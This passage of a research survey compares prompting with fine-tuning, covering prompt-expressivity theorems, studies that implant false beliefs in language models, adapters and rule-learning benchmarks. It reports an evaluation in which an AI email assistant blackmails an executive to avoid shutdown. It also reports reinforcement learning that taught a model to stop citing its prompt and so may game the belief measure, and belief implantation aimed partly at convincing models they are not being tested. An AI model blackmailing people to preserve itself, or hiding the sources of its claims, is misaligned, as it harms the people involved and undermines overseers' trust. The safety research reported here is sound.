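The sorting result follows closely from the derivation, because the sorting model has only one attention layer. The counting result is weaker evidence of a limit in principle, since the models had several layers and a better search might have found a prefix that worked. Those models had also learned only four tasks. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their conclusions apply to large language models.

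### What happens in later layers

The derivation assumes that the layer receives the same content vectors with and without the prefix. That is true of the first layer, but every later layer receives vectors that the prefix has already altered. Petrov and colleagues work out the effect on a second attention layer, ignoring the feed-forward block between them. Write $\mu$ for the value vector that the prefix contributes in the first layer and $H$ for the combined query and key matrices of the second. Apart from a constant factor, the new score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

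$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + (1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\,o_i^\top H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H o_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,o_i^\top H o_j$$

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third depends on the content at $j$, so it can change which word gets the most attention. Suppose the prefix takes half the attention everywhere and two words originally score 2 and 0. The last term is then 0.5 for the first word and 0 for the second. If $\mu^\top H o_j$ is 0 for the first word and 8 for the second, the third term adds 0 and 2. The first two terms are the same for both words, so the second word now leads by 1.5, although it originally trailed by 2.

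A prefix can therefore reorder attention in layers after the first. Petrov and colleagues reply that this is less flexible than fine-tuning, because none of the added terms depends on the content of both positions together. Fine-tuning can change $H$ itself and so create a new rule for which words attend to which. The restriction on prefixes is less likely to hold in a deep model, where feed-forward blocks can combine the altered vectors nonlinearly.

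Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes do change attention patterns in large models. They removed the prefix from the final layer's attention maps, rescaled what was left, and still found clear differences from the original model. The maps came from only one example in each of two datasets. They also compared the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after tuning, with a similarity score of 1 meaning no change. The score was 0.82 for a prefix of 32 vectors and 0.998 for a low-rank adapter. It measures changes in attention only indirectly, since it also falls when heads attend to the same words but pass on different information.

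Prefixes that changed attention more didn't work better. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify emotions from one example of each category, it reached 5.6% accuracy with a prefix and 36.2% with an adapter. They attribute the prefix's poor result to $\alpha_i$, its share of the attention, because a large share obscures the input and a small one gives the prefix hardly any effect. When they moved the prefix's contribution outside the softmax, accuracy rose to 45.2%. But that version adds a trained matrix to each layer, so it is no longer a prompt in any ordinary sense.

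### Models built for prompting

In some transformers, a prompt can specify almost any behavior. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) covers functions from one sequence of vectors to another whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. It shows how to construct, for any desired precision, one transformer that can approximate any such function when given the right soft prompt.

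The construction uses the prompt as a catalog number for a function. Suppose a function takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns two more. Rounding everything to steps of 0.1 leaves 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so there are $100^{100} = 10^{200}$ possible functions. The prompt gives the function's number, which needs at most 200 digits, and the transformer looks up that function's output for the given input.

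Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a soft prompt of one freely chosen vector can specify any mapping from one input token to one output token. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 10 billion such mappings. A text prompt of one token could select at most ten of them, which is one reason results about soft prompts don't apply to text prompts.

These theorems let the designer choose the model with the whole class of functions in mind, whereas someone with a trained language model can choose only the prompt. The theorems therefore don't show that prompting a trained model can produce every function in the class. It isn't obvious why training to predict text would lead a model to develop a catalog of functions, although instruction tuning does train it to carry out what a prompt describes. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026)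 studies the question for random weights, which were neither designed for the purpose nor trained.

The same 2023 paper also contains a negative result, in which the model is fixed before the training examples are chosen. For any one-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, Wang and colleagues construct two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it fit together. Both examples end in the same token, and the prompt's contribution at that token points in the same direction in both, but the two required outputs need contributions in incompatible directions. Tuning the feed-forward block lets the model fit both examples, because the block receives a different vector in each and can learn to treat them differently. In their experiments, lengthening the prompt stopped helping after a point, while a small adapter reduced the error almost to zero.

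### Limits on ordinary text

In September 2026, Yu and colleagues proved several theorems about hard prompts, which are made of real tokens. One positive result is that if the questions are known in advance and the answers have a maximum length, a designer can build a transformer that gives any chosen set of answers when it receives the right prompt. As in the catalog construction, the prompt identifies the set.

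Without a maximum length, no transformer can produce every set of answers through prompts alone, a limit Yu and colleagues call incompleteness. Two questions of equal length can have long answers that are identical except for the last token. There are only so many short prompts, so some of these answers would require a long one. When the model predicts the last token, the few words that distinguish the questions then get almost no attention among the many tokens of the prompt and answer, much as in score dilution. The model therefore makes nearly the same prediction in both cases and can't give both correct tokens a probability much above one half.

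A short prompt also has limited control over a long answer. If the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, its effect on the average log-probability per token shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens and $10^{94}$ answers of twenty. Each prompt can make at most one answer to a given question more likely than not, so for nearly all of those answers, no ten-token prompt can do this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarizes a related result that the amount of information a transformer can memorize through a soft prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

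Neither limit matters much for the glossary. Redefining "doctor" takes little information, and the answer can be a single token.

Very long prompts have the opposite problem, which Yu and colleagues describe as the prompt dominating the answer. Past some length, a prompt that produces a given answer to one question produces it with almost the same probability for any other question of the same length with the same last token, as long as the answer is longer than the question. If ten such questions need ten different answers, the geometric average of the correct answers' probabilities is about one in ten at best.

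The length at which this happens depends on the model's weights and could be very large. If attention scores can range from −10 to 10, a token in the question can get up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as much attention as a token in the prompt. A prompt of a million tokens could then be far too short for the theorem to matter.

Yu and colleagues illustrate their results with 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

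| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A request for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| An outline of this problem's solution | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| The outlines for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

With the short request, the model solved no additional problems, although its first mistake usually came later in the answer. It did worse with the full set of outlines than with only the relevant one, and in one case it followed an outline meant for a different problem. But the full set still led to 18 to 42 more solved problems than no prompt, so these prompts clearly didn't determine the answer regardless of the question. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of prompt length itself, because the outlines contain the main idea of each solution and the short request doesn't.

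### The difficulty of finding a prompt

Even when a suitable prompt exists, it may be very hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists within a given length, for a given model and task, is NP-complete. This means that a proposed prompt is easy to check, but a fast method for always deciding whether one exists would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

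The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle, which is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "x or y or not z". Yu and colleagues convert any such puzzle into a transformer with one question and one required answer. The prompt contains a token for each variable set to true, and the transformer gives the required answer a high enough probability only if every condition holds. Finding out whether any prompt makes that answer probable enough therefore solves the puzzle.

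This result is about the hardest cases, where models are built to encode puzzles. It doesn't show that finding a prompt is hard for any particular language model, and people who search for prompts usually settle for one that is good enough. But it means a failed search is weak evidence that no prompt exists. For a single redefinition, someone can often write down the definition and test it.

### How the results fit together

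The theorems don't contradict one another, because they make different assumptions about the model, the prompt and the task.

| Source | Result | Model | Prompt | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dherin and colleagues | A context acts like a weight change | Any | Any given context | One question at a time |
| Petrov and colleagues | Relative attention stays the same | Any, but only in a layer with unchanged inputs | Vectors or text before the content, any length | Any |
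| Wang and colleagues | A prompt can specify any function in a broad class | Built for the purpose | Soft, long enough for the precision | Any function in the class |
| Wang and colleagues | No prompt fits two particular examples | Given, one layer | Soft, any length | Chosen to defeat that model |
| Yu and colleagues | Some sets of answers are out of reach | Any | Text, length limited by a power of the answer's | Answers of unlimited length |
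| Yu and colleagues | Short prompts have little effect | Any | Text that grows more slowly than the answer | Very long answers |
| Yu and colleagues | Long prompts fix the answer | Any | Text beyond a length set by the model | Questions of equal length and last token |
| Yu and colleagues | Deciding whether a prompt exists is NP-complete | Part of the problem | Text of limited length | Part of the problem |

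Some weight changes can't be matched by any prompt, even while the prompt is present, because a prompt can hold only so much information. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold at most about 2 megabytes, while the GPT-3 adapter described earlier takes up 35. These sizes don't prove that no prompt could match that adapter, since many different adapters may behave alike. But a prompt can't match a weight change whose effect on the model's behavior takes more information to specify than the prompt can hold.

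None of the theorems settles whether, in a deep, trained language model, a readable prompt of practical length can match a weight change as small as one new association that has to hold across many kinds of questions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls relating such formal results to real trained models a central challenge for the field. For now, whether a prompt can match a particular edit has to be tested on the specific model, with more than one question, because Dherin and colleagues' formula can always produce a match on a single question.

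## Making a model treat a claim as true

Researchers have used many kinds of questions to test one such edit, making a model treat a false claim as true. This demands more than a glossary does, because a definition of "doctor" matters only where the word comes up, while a false claim can have consequences for other topics. If cakes baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, ovens would wear out sooner and bakeries would need different safety rules, so a model that treats the claim as true should draw those conclusions too. Safety researchers want this so that they can, for example, convince a model that it isn't being tested, or give it a known false belief to see whether auditors can find it.

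### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. Belief depth has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly. Robustness is whether the model sticks to the claim when made to scrutinize or defend it. Internal representation is whether the model's vectors for the claim resemble those for true statements.

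They tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims differ in how badly they clash with what the model already knows:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the training cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
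| Event after the training cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariffs within days |

The model has no memory that contradicts claims about events after its training cutoff. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues also wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. Without this description, a claim like the cubic law of gravity leaves too many questions unanswered, including whether a year would still be the same length.

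The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the most convincing one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a newer relative of the method that made a model place the Space Needle in Paris. To apply it, they broke each description into single sentences and turned each sentence into a swap, such as 350°F for 450°F.

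The third method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all presuppose the claim. The researchers then train a low-rank adapter on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents average about 500 tokens, so each claim takes about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, which cost around $80 to generate.

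### Using a claim and defending it

Prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning on the 20 million tokens when models had to use the claim indirectly. Slocum and colleagues tested this with practical tasks, questions about the claim's consequences that didn't mention it, and rough estimates of quantities that depend on it, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models usually answered as if the claim were true, though less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Direct editing mostly failed, and could implant one aspect of a claim without the rest.

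The prompt lost its advantage when the claim was challenged. In one test, each model was told "You were just finetuned on something false" and to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, it had to find the error in a text that supported the claim. In a third, a second model argued with it for four turns. The prompted model's belief dropped substantially, while the fine-tuned model's dropped only slightly, except on some egregious claims.

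Conversations about a Kansas vote on abortion show the difference between the prompted and fine-tuned models. Voters rejected a constitutional amendment in 2022, and the implanted claim was that they had passed it. When asked what was false in its earlier answer, the prompted model correctly replied that 59% had voted against the amendment, so the right answer had still been available to it. In a debate, it gradually conceded that its account didn't make sense. The fine-tuned model responded to the same kind of objection with details that supported the claim, such as high turnout in rural counties.

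The comparison with fine-tuning is partly uneven, because challenging the prompted model adds context that competes with the original prompt. An instruction to answer from common sense resembles the one in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where models stopped following a false sentence when told to use their own knowledge. The prompted model may therefore be obeying the later instruction rather than revealing a hidden belief, whereas a fine-tuned model has no earlier instruction to cancel. Why the prompted model gives up the claim matters little, however, to someone who needs it to keep treating the claim as true when challenged.

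Slocum and colleagues tried other prompts, but none worked as well as fine-tuning. One added 20 sample exchanges, eight of which supported the claim. Another put the whole description into the system prompt and did worse than the prompts Claude had written. When they gave the best prompt to models they had already fine-tuned, the models' belief in the egregious claims fell significantly.

More reasoning didn't undo the fine-tuning. In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had a negligible effect on the model's acceptance of six implanted claims, even when the instructions encouraged it to look for contradictions. The model changed its position on a claim partway through in at most 10% of cases. But a model could treat a claim as true in one setting and reject it in another. After training on the cubic law of gravity, Llama used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false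 when asked to critique a text about it.

The evidence from internal representations depends on the probe. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or fine-tuning, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. In the role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, instructions barely changed what the probes detected. A prompt that asserts a claim may affect the representation more than a request to play someone who believes it. Even when the probes classified a claim as true, the prompted model didn't necessarily defend it.

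For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell such claims apart. The probes flagged most of the false claims but missed all five fine-tuned claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. However, a flag doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected this difference.

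### Why some claims resist training

The model's prior predicts fairly well which claims training can implant. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each false answer on multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success on most of their tests. Belief usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but more documents kept helping with egregious claims. For these claims, new documents also worked better than repeated ones. Belief in one egregious claim, about a programming convention, fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions when the researchers trained for just as long on only 2,000 different documents.

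Variety also matters for generality. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on many kinds of documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. This helps explain why direct editing, which targets one association at a time, did poorly. Slocum and colleagues also had trouble expressing their claims as edits. A short sentence lacked the context linking it to the other claims. In a longer one, the vector that AlphaEdit treats as the subject also carried information about the words before it. Running many more edits per claim didn't consistently help.

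Training also differs from prompting in how a warning affects the model. Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When asked, the model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as training on documents without the statement. Training on conversations in which the system prompt told the model to pretend that the claim was true did prevent belief, and the model no longer asserted the claim once that prompt was removed. So training can implant a claim despite a label that says it's false, unless it gives the model a separate role in which to assert the claim.

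### Adapters made in a second

A much faster way of updating weights has the same problem. A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs weights for another network. In systems such as Doc-to-LoRA, it reads a document and produces a low-rank adapter in under a second. The main model can then answer questions about the document without having it in context. *Latent Merger* (2026) presents a way to combine several of these adapters into one.

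Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, tested what happens when the document contradicts the model, for example by moving the capital of the UK to Birmingham. Suppose the model's margin for the familiar answer is $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$, and the adapter shifts the margin toward the document's answer by $\Delta_{\text{adapter}}$. The document wins only if

$$\Delta_{\text{adapter}} > \Delta_{\text{prior}}$$

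The hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that let the model answer questions about documents, but its training did not reward larger shifts against stronger priors. Cheng and colleagues therefore expect the adapter's shift to stay about the same while the prior varies. If every adapter shifts the margin by 4, it overcomes a prior of 3 but not a prior of 6. Multiplying the shift by 1.75 would raise it to 7, enough to overcome both.

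They tried this by enlarging the adapter in its most active layers. In the stronger version, they first asked the model the question without the adapter and enlarged the adapter only if the model answered confidently. The table shows accuracy for Gemma-2B. An answer to a conflict question counts as correct if it matches the false answer in the document.

| Adapter | New facts | Mild conflicts | Medium conflicts | Deep conflicts |
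|---|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 96.7% | 57.8% | 55.7% | 46.4% |
| Enlarged when the model is confident | 97.1% | 78.1% | 83.6% | 71.0% |

The differences between the three levels of conflict are small given that each level has only about 65 questions. Sorting all 194 questions by the strength of the model's prior shows a clearer pattern. With the original adapter, accuracy fell from 68% for the weakest priors to 16% for the strongest. In Mistral-7B, it stayed between 55% and 59% in the three groups with weaker priors and dropped to 19% in the strongest group, which had only 16 questions. Since Mistral-7B got more than 40% of the answers wrong even where the prior was weak, something besides the prior's strength must also have caused errors.

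A prompt may work better than an instant adapter against strong priors. If the adapter adds a fixed amount, each extra nat of prior reduces its margin by a full nat. In Wang's glossary experiments, the corresponding reduction with a prompt was at most about 0.2 nats. It is easier to get a model to accept a definition than a false fact, so the comparison is only suggestive. On medium conflicts, Cheng and colleagues report that the enlarged adapter scored 18 percentage points higher than putting the document in the prompt. The prompt therefore scored about 66%, still higher than the adapter before it was enlarged.

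Enlarging an adapter can also damage unrelated answers. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemma-2B's accuracy dropped from 31.5% to 20.2% with the enlarged adapter. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by switching the adapter off whenever the question shared no significant word with the document. Their tests count an answer as correct if it contains the expected words, so they show which answer the model gives but provide little evidence of how deeply it believes that answer.

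### Training a model to accept claims from its prompt

Changing the weights once can also make later prompts more convincing. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) call this prompt-conditioned synthetic document fine-tuning in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* Each training example has a false claim inside a tag in the system prompt, followed by a document that presupposes the claim. The model learns only to predict the document. With enough different claims, it should learn to treat whatever the tag contains as true, including claims it has never seen.

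Training on these documents alone made the model assert false claims even without the tag. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary questions, either without the tag or with an irrelevant claim inside it, paired with the original model's answers. They also put some true claims in the tag so that the model wouldn't associate the tag with falsehood.

Their main measure is the belief rate, the share of answers that act on the claim and never mention the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, they report that Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training claims and 0.86 with 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, the rate rose by an average of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase. Elsewhere they give a rate of about 0.54 for 100 claims when no answer cites the prompt, so the figures above may include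 some answers that do.

The original model did respond to the tag, despite the low starting point. In a smaller test, it acted on the claim in 30% of answers, but only 8% of answers did so without naming the source. Much of what training changed was whether the model named the source, which an ordinary user would probably want it to do. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the share of answers that acted on the claim reached about 90%, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt.

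The unseen claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. Belief without citation was lower on false claims from two public datasets. It rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000.

When asked about a claim's consequences or for rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on a single claim, except on claims about events after the training cutoff. Slocum and colleagues had found such claims among the easiest to implant. Here the model knew nothing else about the events, so it tended to attribute the claim to the prompt.

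### Checking for disbelief inside the model

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate further, but it also trained the model directly on the measure they used to judge success. They warn that the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. Some failed runs illustrate the risk, including one in which the belief rate reached 1.0 after the model had stopped writing almost any reasoning.

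As a check that doesn't rely on the model's answers, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates a vector from the middle of the model into words. For the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\text{word scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how the later layers would transform that vector. The usual rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ then produce a score for each token. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens meant something like "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count in the middle layers just after the model had read the claim.

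| Model | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Fine-tuned on this claim | 0.006 | – |
| Fine-tuned on a different claim | 0.324 | – |
| Prompt-conditioned | 0.013 | 0.010 |

When the original model read a false claim, its vectors pointed toward words for falsehood. After prompt-conditioned training, this signal nearly disappeared for claims in the tag, as it did for a claim that a model had been fine-tuned on.

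That is evidence that the model isn't just hiding its doubts, but the lens has limits. Training also weakened the signal for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may have become less skeptical of its system prompt in general. Before reinforcement learning, the lens readings didn't predict which claims the model would defend.

Defending the claims remained the weak point. Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask the model whether a claim was accurate, then twice tell it that reliable sources said otherwise. The original model asserted the claim throughout in 0.6% of conversations, the prompt-conditioned model in 47%, and the version with reinforcement learning in 55%. Models fine-tuned on a single claim still did better under this pressure.

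The prompt-conditioned model was, however, less likely than the fine-tuned model to treat invented things as real. For inventions such as a mineral called "orrenite", the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8% against "fictional". The average was 12% after prompt-conditioned training and 34% after fine-tuning on a single claim.

### What the hybrid does to the comparison

Prompt-conditioned training doesn't overwrite any of the associations that later prompts contradict. The claim is in the context, and the researchers chose their training settings so that the model would return to its usual answer when the tag is absent. The weights store a general habit of treating tagged text as knowledge. The exercises with invented word endings and swapped labels similarly gave the model practice in using definitions from its context.

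So the weakness that Slocum and colleagues found in prompts comes partly from how models learn to read them. Chat models learn to treat a system prompt as something they have been told. When Qwen3-8B was trained to treat part of the system prompt as background knowledge, a claim stated there in a single sentence withstood two rebuttals about half the time. This can be explained under the selection view as a new task that takes its details from the context. It also supports the override view, because it shows that a prompt can impose claims that no training document stated if the model has learned to accept them.

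Getting the model to accept claims more readily didn't give more control over its behavior in an early application. Sutradhar and Roger tested a 27-billion-parameter version in a scenario where an AI email assistant could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. It resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs when told in the tag that the setting was real, and in 13 of 120 without that statement. Giving the assistant the goal of putting results above ethics as an ordinary instruction raised blackmail from 11 to 23 of 60 runs. Presenting the goal as a tagged fact about the assistant, which left the model to work out how to act on it, raised blackmail only to 14.

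## Teaching rules and tasks by prompt or by training

A developer who gives a model a product catalog or the rules of a game needs it to apply them to questions that the text doesn't answer directly. To compare prompting and training fairly on this, researchers have to use the same information for both, and it has to be new to the model.

### Turning facts around and combining them

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, invented facts about nonsense creatures and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either as training data or as context. The reversal dataset contained 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The model had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The syllogism dataset contained 69 pairs of statements, such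 as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and the model had to pick the valid conclusion, that all troff are yomp, from six candidates. Context did modestly better than fine-tuning on the reversals and much better on the syllogisms.

The gap was widest on an older dataset about fictional celebrities. The training text might name Daphne Barrington and then describe her as the director of a certain film, while the test gives the description and asks for the name. With the whole training set in its context, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning it was almost never right, though guessing at random among the four options would score 25%. The training text put descriptions before names for a second group of celebrities, and the fine-tuned model preferred those celebrities' names whatever the question. The near-zero score therefore reflects this new bias as well as a failure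 to reverse the facts.

Training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A but never for predicting A after B, which helps explain the failure. When the sentence is in the context, the model can attend to both names, so their order matters less.

Fine-tuning did better when the facts supported one another. The largest dataset used a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects but replaced the words with nonsense, so that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals), abmes are rony (warm-blooded), and gruds must therefore be rony. On this dataset, the fine-tuned model beat chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could infer the reversals from related facts. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" may be able to work out that eagles are birds from a separate statement that eagles have wings.

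Putting the text in context still worked moderately better than fine-tuning on this dataset, even on simple rephrasings of the training facts. But it hardly helped with categories for which the text gave only the parent category, and these remained difficult for both methods. The fine-tuned model trained on all 2,200 short articles, while the prompt held only an eighth of them because the model did worse as the context grew. Many articles repeated the same facts, so the prompt left out less than seven-eighths of the information.

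### Learning a pattern from many examples

Training works better than prompting when the task is to learn a regular pattern. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters invented languages with exact grammars. In one of these languages, a unit can be "3 1" or "1 2 3", and another can be "6 5" or "6 4 5". Further rules arrange the units into groups, and those groups into larger ones, over several levels. The languages could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and the researchers gave no instructions that some models might follow better than others.

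Both routes used the same strings, up to 1,024. Ghosh and colleagues then checked whether each model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly altered ones. For example, "6 5 3 1 8 7" can be part of a valid string, but "6 5 3 1 8 8" can't, because a 7 always follows an 8. This test is fairer than comparing the probabilities of valid strings alone, because a long prompt and a weight update can shift all of a model's probabilities by different amounts.

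Models recognized new strings from the language in the examples better after fine-tuning than when they saw the examples in context, though the results were close for a few models. On other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was similar to the one in the examples. Larger models learned better from context, but size made no difference to fine-tuning.

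Learning from context also depended on which tokens the language used, even though the grammar works the same way with any symbols. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens. The model's existing associations with those tokens may have interfered with learning from the examples, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

These results are consistent with those of Lampinen and colleagues if performance depends on how closely the test resembles the training text. The strings showed each pattern many times, in the same left-to-right form as the test, which suits gradient descent. The questions about celebrities and creatures required an inference missing from the training text, which a model can often make when the facts are in its prompt.

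### The same fact in a different phrasing

A fine-tuned model can fail to recall a fact it has learned when the prompt is phrased slightly differently from the training text. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained Pythia-410M on fictional facts in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right answer when the prompt was the list entry "- Capital of X:". Training four times as long didn't help.

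A second model got identical training on the same facts, but had first seen other facts in five forms, including questions, commands and short dialogues. It answered 97.7% of the list entries correctly, although neither stage of its training had used that form. The earlier facts didn't need to be true, since practice with capitals assigned to the wrong countries still raised accuracy on the list form to 63.9%. Practice with currencies raised it to 90.0%. Some forms remained hard. The second model was right only 16.5% of the time when the prompt was "X's capital is".

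Jang and colleagues trace the difference to the model's internal vector just before the answer. When they copied this vector from a run with the original sentence into a run with the list entry, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. They also trained a model on the usual statements while shifting this vector toward the one that a different phrasing produces. When they removed the shift after training, the model answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training.

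A developer who fine-tunes a model on a rulebook and gets wrong answers can't conclude that the model failed to store the rules, because it may have stored them in a way that lets only a few phrasings of a prompt retrieve them. The problem is probably smaller in chat assistants, which have already been trained to answer many kinds of requests, but Jang and colleagues ran their detailed tests on a model with less than half a billion parameters.

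### Applying a whole set of new rules

In these experiments the context held short, simple statements. The contexts in CL-bench, which Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University released in February 2026, are closer to what a developer might put in a real prompt. According to Epoch AI, they contain fictional legal systems, novel financial instruments and invented game rules, which models can't have learned in pretraining. The benchmark has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. According to *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026), 566 of the tasks require the model to apply a system of rules.

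At launch, ten frontier models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. On May 24, a listing by The Aggregate Digest (2026) showed GPT-5.4 in the lead with 27.9%. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) gave 28.1% as the best reported result. This came from the older GPT-5.1, using a prompting method that made it write out what the context requires, answer, then look for faults in its answer and fix them. All these models predate GPT-6, so the scores may well understate what the strongest models can do now.

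The scoring is also strict. A task has about 17 requirements on average, and a response that misses one gets no credit. If a model met each requirement independently 92% of the time, it would solve

$$0.92^{17} \approx 24\%$$

of the tasks. Real errors tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so this isn't an estimate of how many requirements GPT-5.1 met, but it shows that a low score is compatible with getting most of the details right.

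Missing information doesn't explain the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 of the requirements and traced 95.5% of them to something in the task or context, usually an explicit statement. It also reports that twelve existing methods for helping models use a context did little better than giving the model the full text. But CL-bench has no comparison with fine-tuning, so it can't show whether a model would follow the same rules better after training on them.

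### Counting the gain in bits

A model can thus fail because it lacks a rule or because it doesn't use one it has. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, separate these two failures with a formula that covers both prompts and training. They measure how well a model predicts an answer by the number of bits needed to encode it, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that answer. An answer with probability 1/64 takes six bits, and an answer with probability 1/2 takes one. The gain from a context or a fine-tune is the number of bits it saves on new questions.

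Let $Q$ be the answer and $Z$ the memory that the model builds from the material. For a prompt, $Z$ is the set of stored keys and values. For fine-tuning, it is the new weights. With $P$ for true probabilities, $p$ for the model's predictions using the memory and $p_0$ for its original predictions, the improvement on one answer splits into three factors:

$$\frac{p(Q\mid Z)}{p_0(Q)} = \frac{P(Q\mid Z)}{P(Q)} \times \frac{P(Q)}{p_0(Q)} \times \frac{p(Q\mid Z)}{P(Q\mid Z)}$$

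Taking logarithms and averaging over many cases gives

$$\text{expected gain} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

The information stored is how much the memory reveals about the particular answer. Prior repair is what the model could gain by learning how common each answer is in general. Decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best predictions possible from its memory.

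For example, suppose half of a company's documents define "doctor" as "forest" and the other half define it as "river". When asked what "doctor" means in one of them, the original model gives each of these answers a probability of only 1/64, because it assigns most of the probability to medical meanings. Learning that the two answers are equally common would raise each probability to 1/2, so the prior repair is five bits. Knowing which definition applies would raise the probability of the correct answer from 1/2 to 1, which adds one more bit.

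| What the model receives | Stored | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Gain | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document's glossary, used perfectly | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| The same glossary, with half the probability still on medical answers | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| Only a note that the two definitions are equally common | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |

The model with the imperfectly used glossary and the model with the note gain the same number of bits, but the first needs to make better use of a definition it already has, while the second needs information about which definition applies. In these terms, the residual interference in Wang's glossary experiments is a decoding loss, and the help that models get from examples with random labels counts as prior repair.

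When all the material fits into a transformer's context window, the stored keys and values keep all of its information. The prompt falls short of the best possible prediction only by its decoding loss, so a fine-tune on the same material can't beat it by more than that. In the example, training could improve on the imperfectly used glossary by at most one bit. Conversely, if a fine-tune does half a bit better than the prompt, the prompt's decoding loss must be at least half a bit.

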